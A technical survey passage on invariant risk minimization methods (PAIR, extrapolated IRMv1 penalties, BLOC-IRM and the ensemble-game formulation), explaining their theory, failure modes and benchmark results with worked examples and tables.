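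"Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization" adds V-REx's penalty on the variance of the risks as a third objective, and proves that this recovers the invariant predictor in a family of two-bit problems. Its method, PAIR, trains in two phases. The first reduces the ordinary risk. In the second, a solver reweights the three gradients at each step, aiming to make the losses equal after each is multiplied by a preference set by the user.

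In most experiments, the preferences were 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the V-REx penalty. If the risk were 0.5, the targets for the two penalties would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5 × 10⁻¹³. The solver therefore pushes the penalties as low as it can while limiting the increase in risk. Setting the weights from the gradients of the final classifier alone worked as well as using those of the whole network, and required less computation.

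On Colored MNIST, PAIR reached 69.2%, compared with 67.3% for IRMv1 and 68.6% for V-REx. On a version based on the counterexample, PAIR reached 83.7%, IRMv1 76.8% and V-REx 82.9%. V-REx alone therefore achieved most of PAIR's improvement over IRMv1. But using both penalties with fixed weights gave only 65.8% and 81.6%, so adjusting the weights seems to help when there are two penalties.

Chen and colleagues also used WILDS, a benchmark of data with realistic differences between places, people or experiments:

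| Dataset | Measure | ERM | IRMv1 | Both penalties, fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Average accuracy | 70.3% | 64.2% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst-group accuracy | 32.3% | 30.0% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | Macro F1 | 30.8 | 15.1 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
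| PovertyMap (satellite images) | Worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Average accuracy | 29.9% | 8.2% | 28.7% | 28.8% |

PAIR did better than IRMv1 on all six datasets and better than ERM on four, although the Camelyon17 results varied by about seven points between runs. On RxRx1, IRMv1 and V-REx reached about 8% each, yet the two penalties together reached 28.7% even with fixed weights. This suggests that something besides the penalties, perhaps the warm-up or the tuning, differed between the runs.

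PAIR inherits V-REx's assumption that the label is equally noisy in every environment. The river example violates this assumption, and no linear predictor there satisfies both penalties, so a better compromise between them would not necessarily give a better predictor.

### When the network fits every example

A large network can lower its training loss almost to zero by memorising examples. The IRMv1 penalty then vanishes too, whatever features the network uses. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved a general form of this. If the risk R in an environment cannot be negative, and its slope with respect to w changes at a rate of at most L, then

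(dR/dw)² ≤ 2 × L × R

A small risk implies a small slope, because the risk cannot fall below zero and moving w downhill by the size of the slope divided by L would lower it by at least the squared slope divided by 2L.

For example, if a network gives the correct label a logit of 10, the cross-entropy is about 0.00005 and its slope about −0.0005. A network that does this for every training example has a negligible penalty in every environment. IRMv1 then becomes ERM in practice, because the penalty is nearly the same for all such memorising networks.

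On Colored MNIST, a network using shape alone can reach at most 75% accuracy. Training accuracy well above that, together with a penalty near zero, suggests that the network is using colour, memorising labels or both.

Larger networks should therefore have more trouble, and Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all the methods they tested became less accurate when they widened the hidden layers beyond the usual 390 units. Bayesian IRM and sparse IRM were among the most resistant to this loss at 800 units or more. Bayesian IRM averages over plausible parameter values instead of relying on a single set, and sparse IRM removes connections to limit the network's capacity.

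Yoshida and Slavakis instead changed the penalty to imitate more varied environments. IRMv1 averages the slope over an environment's examples and then squares it. Their version squares each example's slope first:

J_e = E[ ( d/dw ℓ(w × Φ(X^e), Y^e) at w = 1 )² ]

J_e is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty. It is a simple average over examples, so a weighted sum of the J_e describes a mixture of the environments. Negative weights extrapolate beyond the training data, as in Krueger and colleagues' MM-REx. The mm-IRMv1 version of the method uses the weights that make the penalty largest, with a lower limit on each weight. With two environments and a limit of −1, the penalty is twice the larger J_e minus the smaller. The v-IRMv1 version adds the variance of the J_e to their sum.

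They tested these on regressions with five causes and five effects, using pairs of environments that became progressively more alike. The table shows the mean squared error in the causal coefficients, whose correct values are all 1:

| Training environments | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

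The new penalties reduced the error in every case, but in the hardest case even the best method did no better than setting all the causal coefficients to zero, which would give an error of exactly 1. Each figure is an average over only three runs, and some runs differed greatly.

On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, an image network with about 11.7 million parameters, v-IRMv1 raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. With a network of 0.3 million parameters, accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 65.9%. This fits the diagnosis that the original penalty's weakness affects large networks most. mm-IRMv1 was the best of the three on the small network but not on the large one, perhaps because its gradient changes abruptly whenever a different environment becomes the worst.

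During the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST, IRMv1's penalty approached zero, while the new methods had higher penalties and better test results. However, the settings for these runs came from test-environment data. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM reached 76.7%, IRMv1 75.5% and v-IRMv1 75.9%.

The new penalty also has two weaknesses. First, it can penalise an invariant predictor. For the correct rule in the river example, J_e is 400 in one region and 1,600 in the other, because individual days are noisy even when the average is right. Second, if a network fits every example, every individual slope is close to zero, and so is J_e. Extrapolation can discourage memorisation during training, but it cannot detect a network that has already memorised everything.

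### Batch size and gradient noise

Gradient noise can help IRMv1, but it can also harm it, because squaring a slope estimated from a single batch inflates the penalty. Even with 1,000 examples per environment, the excess for a shape-only predictor on Colored MNIST would be about 0.00045, which a penalty weight of a million turns into 450, far more than the risk. Multiplying slopes estimated from two separate batches removes this bias, though individual steps remain noisy.

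Minibatch noise may help training escape a poor local minimum. Early experiments on Colored MNIST used all 50,000 training examples at every step, so they had no such noise. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues compared full-batch training with batches of 1,024 for seven methods, averaging accuracy over 19 test environments in which colour disagreed with the label between 5% and 95% of the time.

Smaller batches raised the mean accuracy of the seven methods from 67.0% to 68.4%. IRMv1 improved from 67.1% to 68.3%, and the gap between its best and worst environments narrowed from 3.4 to 2.0 points. For the ensemble game, in which each environment controls one classifier, the gap narrowed from 8.8 to 1.7 points. Three techniques designed for large batches helped less. The best, with a mean accuracy of 67.6%, was sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where small changes do not raise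 the loss much.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, however. The full-batch runs made 500 updates, while the small-batch runs made nearly 10,000 over 200 epochs with batches of 1,024. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also tuned the small-batch runs but kept the original settings for the full-batch ones. Smaller batches are still worth trying, since they improved every method and allowed a shorter warm-up of 50 epochs.

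### BLOC-IRM

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also proposed a method that returns to the original two-level problem, in which one fits classifiers inside the search for a representation. They started from the ensemble game but wanted a single classifier at the end, not an average of several different ones. Each step of their method, BLOC-IRM, has three parts:

1. Each environment takes the shared classifier and improves it by one gradient step on its own data.
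2. The method averages the resulting classifiers to obtain a new shared one.
3. It updates the representation to reduce the shared classifier's risk, plus the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to all the classifier's weights.

The penalty in the third part is needed because an average of classifiers may not be optimal for any environment. Without it, the gradients stayed large throughout training. Replacing it with IRMv1's penalty, which tests a single rescaling of the output, lowered BLOC-IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 69.5% to 67.1%, and using V-REx's penalty lowered it to 62.7%.

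BLOC-IRM had the highest average accuracy on all seven datasets in the study, usually by a small margin:

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.2% | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 49.8% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Colored Object | 41.1% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| CelebA | 72.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
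| PACS | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

The first four datasets have artificial spurious features, such as added colours or digits. BLOC-IRM's advantage over ERM was one point or less on the other three, which have no such features. On Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, BLOC-IRM reached 84.2%, compared with 83.1% for ERM and 76.9% for IRMv1. This result is clearly better than IRMv1's but gives little reason to prefer BLOC-IRM to ERM.

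BLOC-IRM did less well in a later comparison by Yoshida and Slavakis. Its average accuracy across Colored MNIST, Colored FashionMNIST, PACS and VLCS was 64.2%, below IRMv1's 68.2%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Yoshida and Slavakis used full batches for the coloured datasets and chose test environments differently. Still, BLOC-IRM's advantage evidently depends on the training set-up.

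### Telling a failed search from a bad objective

If training ends at a poor predictor, a better optimiser helps only if the objective favours a better predictor. On a synthetic problem, one can check this by calculating the objective at the correct solution. If it is lower there than where training stopped, the optimiser failed. If it is higher, the objective is at fault, and a better optimiser would just reach a wrong predictor more reliably. The trap at zero is an optimiser failure, while Kamath and colleagues' counterexample shows a bad objective.

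Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou ran a related test, starting from a network that had not learned to use colour. They trained it on Colored MNIST with the colours removed, then continued training on the coloured data with six methods, each at its largest penalty weight. Test accuracy fell as the networks came to rely on colour. The penalties, which the random-start experiments had shown to make training hard, were also too weak to preserve a good solution.

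The penalties may either have spurious solutions or be too weak to counter the risk term. The spurious solutions that Kamath and colleagues found do not exist in the two-bit version of this problem, so for IRMv1 a weak penalty or memorisation seems more likely.

The search may also be hard for any algorithm. With the squared loss and a linear predictor, IRMv1's conditions form a system of quadratic equations, one per environment. Solving such systems in general is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves them all quickly. That doesn't prove that IRM is equally hard, because its equations have a special form and there are often only a few of them. But it is a reason not to expect a better learning rate or schedule to always work.

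| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two-label loss near 0.69, accuracy near 50%, penalty near zero | Training is stuck beside the zero predictor | Ordinary training first, or a start from Bonsai features |
| Results change greatly with the length of the warm-up | The risk and the penalty conflict | Several warm-up lengths, Bonsai features or PAIR |
| Penalty near zero, but training accuracy higher than invariant features allow | The network is memorising examples or using spurious features | A smaller or sparser network, Bayesian IRM or v-IRMv1 |
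| The penalty shrinks when the batch grows, with the network unchanged | Squaring a noisy slope inflates the penalty | Two separate batches per environment |
| Full-batch training settles at a poor result | Too few updates or too little noise | Smaller batches, with the settings tuned again |
| Training moves away from a known good solution and the objective falls | The objective favours the wrong predictor | A larger penalty weight, a different penalty or more varied environments |

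## Setting the environments against each other in a game

IRMv1 needs a penalty weight, and it checks only whether rescaling the output would help, not whether some other classifier would do better. Ahuja and colleagues' "Invariant Risk Minimization Games" avoids both limitations by turning IRM into a game between the training environments. Each environment has its own classifier, but every prediction uses the average of all the classifiers. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the risk in its own environment. This process is meant to converge only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

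### The players and their payoffs

Suppose there are m training environments with classifiers w¹ to w^m, all applied to the same representation Φ. The ensemble classifier is their average:

w^av = (w¹ + w² + … + w^m) / m

For classification, the ensemble averages the scores for each class before turning them into probabilities. If one classifier gives "cow" a score of 3, another gives it −1, and both give "camel" 0, the average score for "cow" is 1, which gives it a probability of 73%.

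The constrained problem is now:

minimise Σ R^e(w^av∘Φ) over Φ and w¹, …, w^m, summing over all e in E_tr

subject to: for every e in E_tr, no classifier w̄ has R^e( (w̄ + Σ_{q≠e} w^q)/m ∘ Φ ) < R^e(w^av∘Φ)

The game has the same objective as IRM but a different constraint. IRM requires one classifier to be the best choice in every environment, while the game requires that no environment's risk can be lowered by changing only its own classifier and keeping the others fixed.

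For a given Φ, the constraint describes a Nash equilibrium. The players are the training environments, and each player's action is a classifier w^e from a class H of permitted classifiers. The utility of environment e is −R^e(w^av∘Φ), so lower risk means higher utility. A player moves when the training procedure changes its classifier to reduce the loss on its dataset.

In this *non-zero-sum* game, one player's gain need not be another's loss. In the river example, replacing the rule that always predicts zero with the rainfall rule lowers the risk from 20 to 10 in the first region and from 40 to 20 in the second. The regions conflict only over the gauge, because its best coefficient differs between them. The game is therefore adversarial in a looser sense than a minimax problem. It also differs from the game in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), where a second player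 picks the environment after seeing the predictor.

### Why equilibria and invariant predictors coincide

The main theorem in "Invariant Risk Minimization Games" states that the ensemble predictors at the pure Nash equilibria, where each player chooses a single classifier, are exactly the invariant predictors. It assumes only that adding two classifiers in H, or multiplying one by a number, always gives another classifier in H. Ahuja and colleagues call this *affine closure*. They prove each direction of the theorem by contradiction.

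**Every invariant predictor is an equilibrium.** Let w be a classifier that is optimal on Φ in every environment, and let the players choose any classifiers that average to w, for instance by all choosing w. If environment e could lower its risk by switching to another classifier, the new average would have a lower risk than w in e. The new average would also belong to H, because it is a scaled sum of classifiers in H, so w would not be optimal in e, which contradicts our assumption.

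**Every equilibrium is an invariant predictor.** Take an equilibrium with average w^av, and suppose that another classifier w′ in H has a lower risk in environment e. That environment could then switch to

w̃ = m × w′ − Σ_{q≠e} w^q

which also belongs to H. The new average is

(w̃ + Σ_{q≠e} w^q) / m = w′

A single environment can therefore make the ensemble equal any classifier in H by cancelling out the others' contributions. If w^av were not optimal in some environment, that environment could lower its risk this way, so at equilibrium w^av must be optimal in every environment.

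If Φ returns only rainfall in the river example, the best coefficient is 1 in both regions. Any two coefficients that average to 1, such as 0.4 and 1.6 or −5 and 7, therefore form an equilibrium.

Suppose that Φ returns only the gauge reading, for which the best coefficient is 0.952 in the first region and 0.976 in the second. If the second region's coefficient is 1, the first region's best response is 0.905, which brings the average to 0.952. The second region's best response is 1.046, and the first region's next response is 0.858. The two coefficients keep moving apart and no equilibrium exists, so this representation violates the constraint.

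As the rainfall example shows, the individual classifiers at an equilibrium may be very different, and only their average matters. Linear classifiers can be merged into one at the end, but neural networks generally all have to be kept. This drawback led Zhang and colleagues to develop BLOC-IRM.

Because the two sets of predictors are the same, both the results about exact IRM and its failures carry over to the game. The published version restates Arjovsky and colleagues' Theorem 9 for the game, and the theorem still requires many diverse environments. If there are too few environments and a mixture of greenness and brightness passes as invariant as a result, that mixture is also an equilibrium.

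However, the game avoids the failures caused by IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes removing this restriction as an advantage of the game. For instance, the misleading predictor in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit counterexample is not an equilibrium when the players have non-linear classifiers.

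### Which classifiers satisfy the theorem

Linear classifiers, polynomials and kernel methods satisfy the closure condition. So do boosted models, which add up simple predictors, as long as the number of predictors is unlimited. The condition also holds for L^p spaces, which contain every function whose absolute value raised to the power p has a finite integral.

Ahuja and colleagues extend the proof to ReLU networks, which can approximate any integrable function arbitrarily closely if their depth is unlimited. If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the score, as is true of cross-entropy, an average error of ε in the score changes the risk by at most L × ε. A network close enough to w̃ would therefore still lower the environment's risk.

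The fixed-size networks that people train in practice do not generally satisfy the condition. Representing the sum of two networks with 390 units per layer generally takes a network with 780 units per layer. An environment limited to 390 units per layer may therefore be unable to cancel the other environments' classifiers and replace them with the one that has the lowest risk.

### When an equilibrium exists

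The equivalence theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. One exists if Φ returns the direct causes of the label, the expected label is the same function g of those causes in every environment, and H contains g and satisfies the closure condition. Under the squared loss, g is then optimal in every environment, and any set of players' predictors that combine to give g is an equilibrium.

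Ahuja and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists in two cases, without assuming anything about how the data arose. In the first, the classifiers are linear, their coefficients must lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, and the loss is convex and continuous in the coefficients. A pure equilibrium then exists for any Φ, by a 1952 theorem of Gérard Debreu.

But a bounded set is not closed under scaling, so this equilibrium need not be invariant. Suppose the coefficients in the game with only the gauge must lie between −2 and 2. The game then has an equilibrium where the second region's coefficient is 2 and the first's is about −0.10. Their average is 0.952, which is best for the first region. A higher average would be better for the second region, but its coefficient is already at the limit. If every coefficient lies strictly inside the limits, the equilibrium does give an invariant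 predictor.

The second result, for neural networks with bounded weights, guarantees only a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each environment chooses a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. The equivalence theorem applies to pure equilibria, so it does not guarantee invariance for a mixed one.

### F-IRM: a fixed representation

The simpler version of the method, F-IRM, fixes Φ to the identity, so every classifier receives the raw input. Ahuja and colleagues justify this with a second theorem, which assumes that H is an L^p space and covers representations that are invertible, differentiable and limited in how fast they can change. Under these conditions, the game played on the raw input recovers every invariant predictor in L^p that such representations allow, because an invertible representation loses no information and a flexible enough classifier can undo it.

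This is also the theorem's main limitation, because IRM relies on Φ to discard spurious features and an invertible Φ cannot do so. If the classifiers can use the whole input without restriction, an invariant predictor exists only under covariate shift, when the best prediction from the whole input is the same in every environment, and in that case ERM is already enough.

Colored MNIST does not meet this condition. When shape and colour both point to the same label, that label is correct 92% of the time in one training environment and 96% in the other. The theorem therefore does not apply to F-IRM on this dataset.

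The appendix to "Invariant Risk Minimization Games" argues that the game on raw inputs still recovers the predictor based on the label's direct causes. But one step of the proof assumes that the noise in the label is unrelated to all the inputs, including those that are not causes. This is false when an input is an effect of the label. If the task is to predict a river's height from rainfall and a gauge reading, for example, the gauge reading also reflects whatever made the river higher or lower than the rainfall alone would suggest.

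*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) makes the limit precise for linear regression with two environments. If Φ is the identity and the coefficients are unbounded, an equilibrium exists only when least squares gives the same coefficients in both environments. In the river example the two regions' coefficients differ, so there is no equilibrium. Bounding the coefficients guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is invariant. F-IRM's results on data of this kind must therefore depend on how training proceeds and when it stops.

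### V-IRM: a learned representation

V-IRM learns Φ as well. The two versions otherwise use the same algorithm:

```
start with a classifier w_e for each environment e
w_av = average of all the w_e
repeat until the stopping rule applies:
    F-IRM: keep Φ(x) = x
    V-IRM: take one gradient step on Φ to reduce
           the sum of R_e(w_av ∘ Φ) over all environments
    repeat K times:
        for each environment e in turn:
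            take one gradient step on w_e to reduce R_e(w_av ∘ Φ),
                keeping the other classifiers fixed
            w_av = average of all the w_e
```

Each environment takes K turns between updates of Φ, and K was 1 in the V-IRM experiments. These turns only approximate best-response dynamics, because each is a single gradient step instead of a full minimisation. Training often oscillates instead of settling, so the stopping rule matters a good deal.

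The algorithm has no penalty weight and, unlike IRMv1, does not need to differentiate a gradient. Each classifier's update uses data from only one environment, so the method suits *federated learning*, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. *FL Games* (2022) adapts the method to that setting.

V-IRM only roughly follows the constrained problem. Its step on Φ is ordinary training on the total risk and ignores whether the environments will still agree afterwards. In the river example, suppose training has reached the correct solution, where Φ returns only rainfall and the average coefficient is 1. Neither region can improve by changing its own coefficient. But including a little of the gauge reading in Φ would lower the total risk, so the next step on Φ leads away from the solution. If everything is linear, all the updates stop only at the predictor that always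 predicts zero.

### Results from 2020

Ahuja and colleagues tested both versions on Colored MNIST and on three similar datasets they made. Colored Fashion MNIST has coloured pictures of clothing and footwear, and Colored Desprites has coloured circles and squares. Structured Noise Fashion MNIST also uses the clothing and footwear pictures, but its spurious feature is a small square of noise in one of two corners.

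The three new datasets have the same label noise and strength of spurious correlation as Colored MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in per cent as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. The last column is for pictures with no spurious feature.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | F-IRM | V-IRM | ERM, no spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 71.4 ± 0.7 |
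| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |
| Colored Desprites | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 67.0 ± 0.7 |
| Structured Noise Fashion MNIST | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |

Training for the worst environment did little better than ERM, with accuracies between 10.3% and 29.2%.

The game's mean accuracy was clearly higher than IRMv1's only on Colored Fashion MNIST, where V-IRM led by 15 points. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 led F-IRM by 3 points, less than one would expect from chance variation over ten runs.

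All three invariant methods scored near 50% on Colored Desprites, as did V-IRM on Colored MNIST. This is no better than guessing, because each task has two classes of roughly equal size. These methods still scored far above ERM, but only because ERM relied on colour, which indicates the wrong class for 90% of the test pictures. Circles and squares are easy to tell apart, and ERM reached 67% on them without colour, so the invariant methods failed to learn a simple and useful feature.

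The clearer gain was in consistency. Both versions of the game had a smaller standard deviation than IRMv1 on all four datasets. This is useful in practice, because without data from the test environment it is hard to tell a good run from a bad one. (V-IRM's tiny spread on Colored Desprites, however, only means that it failed every time.)

IRMv1's large spread may partly reflect how Ahuja and colleagues trained it. They used 500 steps with batches of 256, only a few passes through the data, whereas the original experiments used the whole training set at every step. Yoshida and Slavakis later obtained 74.3 ± 1.1 with IRMv1 on Colored Fashion MNIST, compared with Ahuja and colleagues' 55.3 ± 12.4.

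The game's advantage in consistency also disappeared when Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size on Colored MNIST. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.4 points with full batches and 0.2 with small ones, while IRMv1's was 0.3 with both. The game's average accuracy was 1.4 points below IRMv1's with full batches. With small batches, it was 0.3 to 1.5 points below IRMv1's on each of their seven datasets, and slightly below ERM's on the three without artificial spurious features.

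The 2020 training accuracies are another reason for doubt. A predictor that ignores the spurious feature should be about equally accurate in training and in the test. On Structured Noise Fashion MNIST, F-IRM's accuracy was 51.5% in training and 62.0% in the test, and V-IRM's was 47.7% and 61.5%. If these differences come from the noise square, V-IRM was right about 45% of the time when the square agreed with the label and 63% when it did not. It had apparently learned to predict against the square, which helps when the test environment reverses the correlation. IRMv1 showed the same pattern on this dataset, with 52.6% in training and 63.9% in the test.

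Zhang and colleagues found something similar on Colored MNIST with full batches. The game did better than IRMv1 when colour disagreed with the label 90% of the time, as in the usual test, but worse when it disagreed less than 40% of the time.

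## Why the game oscillates and how to make it settle

When Ahuja and colleagues trained the ensemble game on Colored Fashion MNIST with a fixed representation, training accuracy rose at first and then oscillated between about 88% and 75%. The ensemble's correlation with colour was strong when accuracy was high and almost zero when accuracy was low.

In the pooled training pictures, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and the item's shape agrees with it 75% of the time. At the top of each swing, the ensemble therefore relies on colour and has memorised a few of the flipped labels. At the bottom, it is about as accurate as a predictor that uses shape alone.

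### What happens in each turn

With cross-entropy, the error that training passes back to a classifier is the correct label minus the ensemble's predicted probability. Two classifiers would receive the same error on the same picture, but each trains only on pictures from its own environment.

Suppose the ensemble gives probability q to the label that colour suggests. If colour is right for a fraction r of an environment's pictures, the average push on the ensemble's use of colour is

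r × (1 − q) − (1 − r) × q = r − q

At q = 0.85, this is −0.05 in the environment where colour is 80% reliable and +0.05 in the one where it is 90% reliable. The two environments push in opposite directions whenever q is between 0.8 and 0.9. Ahuja and colleagues describe the resulting cycle as follows:

1. The ensemble relies on colour, and the 80% environment takes its turn. Most of its pictures are already classified correctly, so the errors come mainly from the 6,000 of its 30,000 pictures with misleading colours. Its classifier shifts towards treating colour as evidence for the opposite label. This cancels the other classifier's use of colour, and the ensemble's accuracy falls.
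2. The 90% environment takes its turn. Only 3,000 of its pictures have misleading colours, and using colour would now correct many errors. Its classifier relies more heavily on colour, and accuracy recovers.

The swings are weak early in training because using colour then improves predictions in both environments. They grow once colour can correct few of the remaining errors, most of which come from pictures where it misleads.

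This explains the direction of the swings but not their size. If each environment found its exact best response, the ensemble would give colour a logit of 1.39 after one environment's turn and 2.20 after the other's. The right logit for shape is only 1.10, so the ensemble would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and its accuracy would stay at 85%. The state with almost no dependence on colour is therefore probably an overshoot, caused by taking a few gradient steps on the current errors. The plots that show the swings most clearly used five steps per turn, although the swings also appeared with the single step used for the accuracy results.

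### Stopping at the low point

Ahuja and colleagues used the overshoot to decide when to stop training. They trained for at least one pass through the data, about 234 steps, so that the oscillations could become stable. They then stopped as soon as the accuracy fell below a threshold, which they chose by looking at the accuracy plot.

The rule needs no labels from the test environment, but it assumes that the spurious feature is the one that raises training accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' MCOLOR dataset, where the stronger feature is the invariant one, the rule would favour the wrong state. Choosing the threshold also requires some idea of how accurate an invariant predictor should be. Ahuja and colleagues knew this accuracy was 75% because they had flipped a quarter of the labels.

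Even with this knowledge, the rule did not reliably stop training at an invariant predictor. On Colored Fashion MNIST, the fixed-representation game ended with 62.3% accuracy in training and 69.3% in testing. If the training and test data differ only in how often colour agrees with the label, the ensemble was right 61% of the time when colour agreed and 70% when it did not, so it was predicting slightly against colour. On Colored MNIST, the same calculation gives 64% and 59%, so there the ensemble was still predicting slightly in line with colour.

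When Ahuja and colleagues trained the game with a learned representation for longer on Colored Desprites, it kept oscillating. They find this reassuring because the model keeps returning to a state that ignores colour. But test accuracy on that dataset was only 50%, so the model may not have learned anything else in that state.

### Why there may be nothing to settle at

Best-response dynamics are known to converge only in special classes of games with continuous actions, and the ensemble game is not known to be one of them. A more basic problem is that the game may have no equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues found in *Linear Regression Games* that, with a fixed representation and unbounded linear classifiers, an equilibrium exists only if the environments' least-squares solutions agree.

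Suppose two environments have coefficients w₁ and w₂, and both must predict with the sum w₁ + w₂. (Using the sum instead of the average changes only the scale.) At an equilibrium, the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to its own coefficients must be zero, which happens only if the sum equals that environment's least-squares solution. If the two solutions differ, the sum cannot equal both, so there is no equilibrium.

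The earlier theorem about the game on raw inputs does not remove this obstacle, because it assumes that some one-to-one representation allows an invariant predictor. For linear predictors, that assumption fails when the least-squares solutions on the full input differ between environments.

An example with a single feature shows what training does instead. Let the best coefficient be 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. Both weights start at zero, and each environment moves to its exact best response:

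| Turn | Environment that moves | w₁ | w₂ | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Second | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Second | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | First | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Second | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | First | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The ensemble alternates between 1 and 2 forever while the two weights drift apart without limit, so someone tracking only the ensemble would miss the drift.

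Small gradient steps remove the oscillation but do not solve the problem. If both environments use the same step size, their steps add up to roughly one step of ERM on the pooled data. The ensemble then settles at the ERM solution, while the individual weights continue to drift. That solution is 1.5 here if the feature has the same variance in both environments. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, the unbounded game ended with the same coefficients as ERM to two decimal places.

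### Bounding the weights

Now suppose that both weights must stay between −3 and 3. Play is the same up to turn 7. The second environment's best response would then be 4, but its weight is already at the limit, so nothing changes. The game has reached an equilibrium at −2 and 3, with an ensemble value of 1.

If the best coefficients are −1 and 1 instead, the weights move to their limits of −3 and 3, and the ensemble value is 0. Each environment could lower its risk by moving its weight further, but the limits prevent this.

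"Linear Regression Games" builds its method on this effect. Every coefficient of every environment must lie between −w_sup and w_sup. Ahuja and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the resulting equilibrium for two environments, under three conditions:

- The features have mean zero, and none is an exact linear combination of the others.
- Both environments' least-squares coefficients lie within the limits.
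- Any feature whose least-squares coefficient differs between the environments is uncorrelated with every other feature.

The game then splits into a separate contest over each varying coefficient, like the one in the example. If the two least-squares coefficients have the same sign, the ensemble takes the one closer to zero. If they have opposite signs, it takes zero. If they are equal, it keeps their shared value.

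In Theorem 3, Ahuja and colleagues prove that best-response dynamics reach this equilibrium under the same conditions. Each turn is an ordinary least-squares problem with limits on the coefficients, so, unlike IRMv1, the method never has to solve a non-convex problem. They bound the number of turns by 2w_sup / Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap between two differing coefficients. In the example this bound is 6. The second weight reaches its limit on turn 6, and the first environment needs one more turn to respond. Wider limits give the same result but take more turns to reach it.

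A simpler procedure, in which each weight moves by a small fixed amount in the direction that reduces its environment's error, also provably ends within a chosen distance of the equilibrium. If the features have the same covariances in both environments, a known result on learning in games implies convergence even when varying features are correlated. But the formula for the ensemble then no longer applies, so the equilibrium may not predict well.

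### How close the result is to the ideal predictor

Taking the smaller coefficient makes the predictor more cautious, but not necessarily invariant. To compare it with ERM, Ahuja and colleagues assume that the data arise as follows:

Y ← γ · X₁ + η_e · H + noise

X₂ ← α_e Y + Θ_e H + noise

H is a hidden variable that influences the label and the spurious features X₂. The ideal predictor uses the coefficients γ for X₁ and zero for X₂.

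The guarantee applies when the label does not influence X₂ (α_e = 0) and Θ_e is orthogonal, which keeps the spurious features uncorrelated. If the spurious coefficients also vary and the least-squares solutions lie within the limits, the bounded game's predictor is closer to the ideal than the ERM predictor, except for particular mixes of the two environments. If every spurious coefficient changes sign between the environments, the game recovers the ideal predictor exactly. These results require only two environments, whereas Theorem 9 for IRM requires more as the number of features grows.

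For example, let Y be a river's level, H the unmeasured soil moisture, and X₂ a satellite reading of how green the plants are, equal to H plus noise. If H and this noise both have variance 1, the least-squares coefficient for greenness is η_e / 2. If η_e is 2 in one region and 4 in the other, the coefficients are 1 and 2. The game returns 1, which is better than the 1.5 that ERM returns on equal amounts of data, but its predictor still uses greenness.

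With more than two environments, the game returns the median coefficient if the number of coefficients is odd, and applies the two-environment rule to the middle two if it is even. The comparison with ERM does not carry over in general, although Ahuja and colleagues state that it does. If the greenness coefficients in three equally large environments were 0.1, 2 and 2.1, the game would return 2 and ERM would return 1.4, which is closer to zero. This happens because the median does not depend on how far the lowest coefficient is from the others.

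### Experiments with the bounded game

The theory leaves out features that are effects of the label, so Ahuja and colleagues tested these separately. Their smallest experiment had one cause and one effect, with correct coefficients of 1 and 0:

| Method | Cause | Effect | Squared error in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Unbounded game | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Game with a penalty on large weights | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
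| IRM | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Bounded game | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A penalty that merely discourages large weights was not enough. The improvement came only when the weights reached a firm limit and cancelled.

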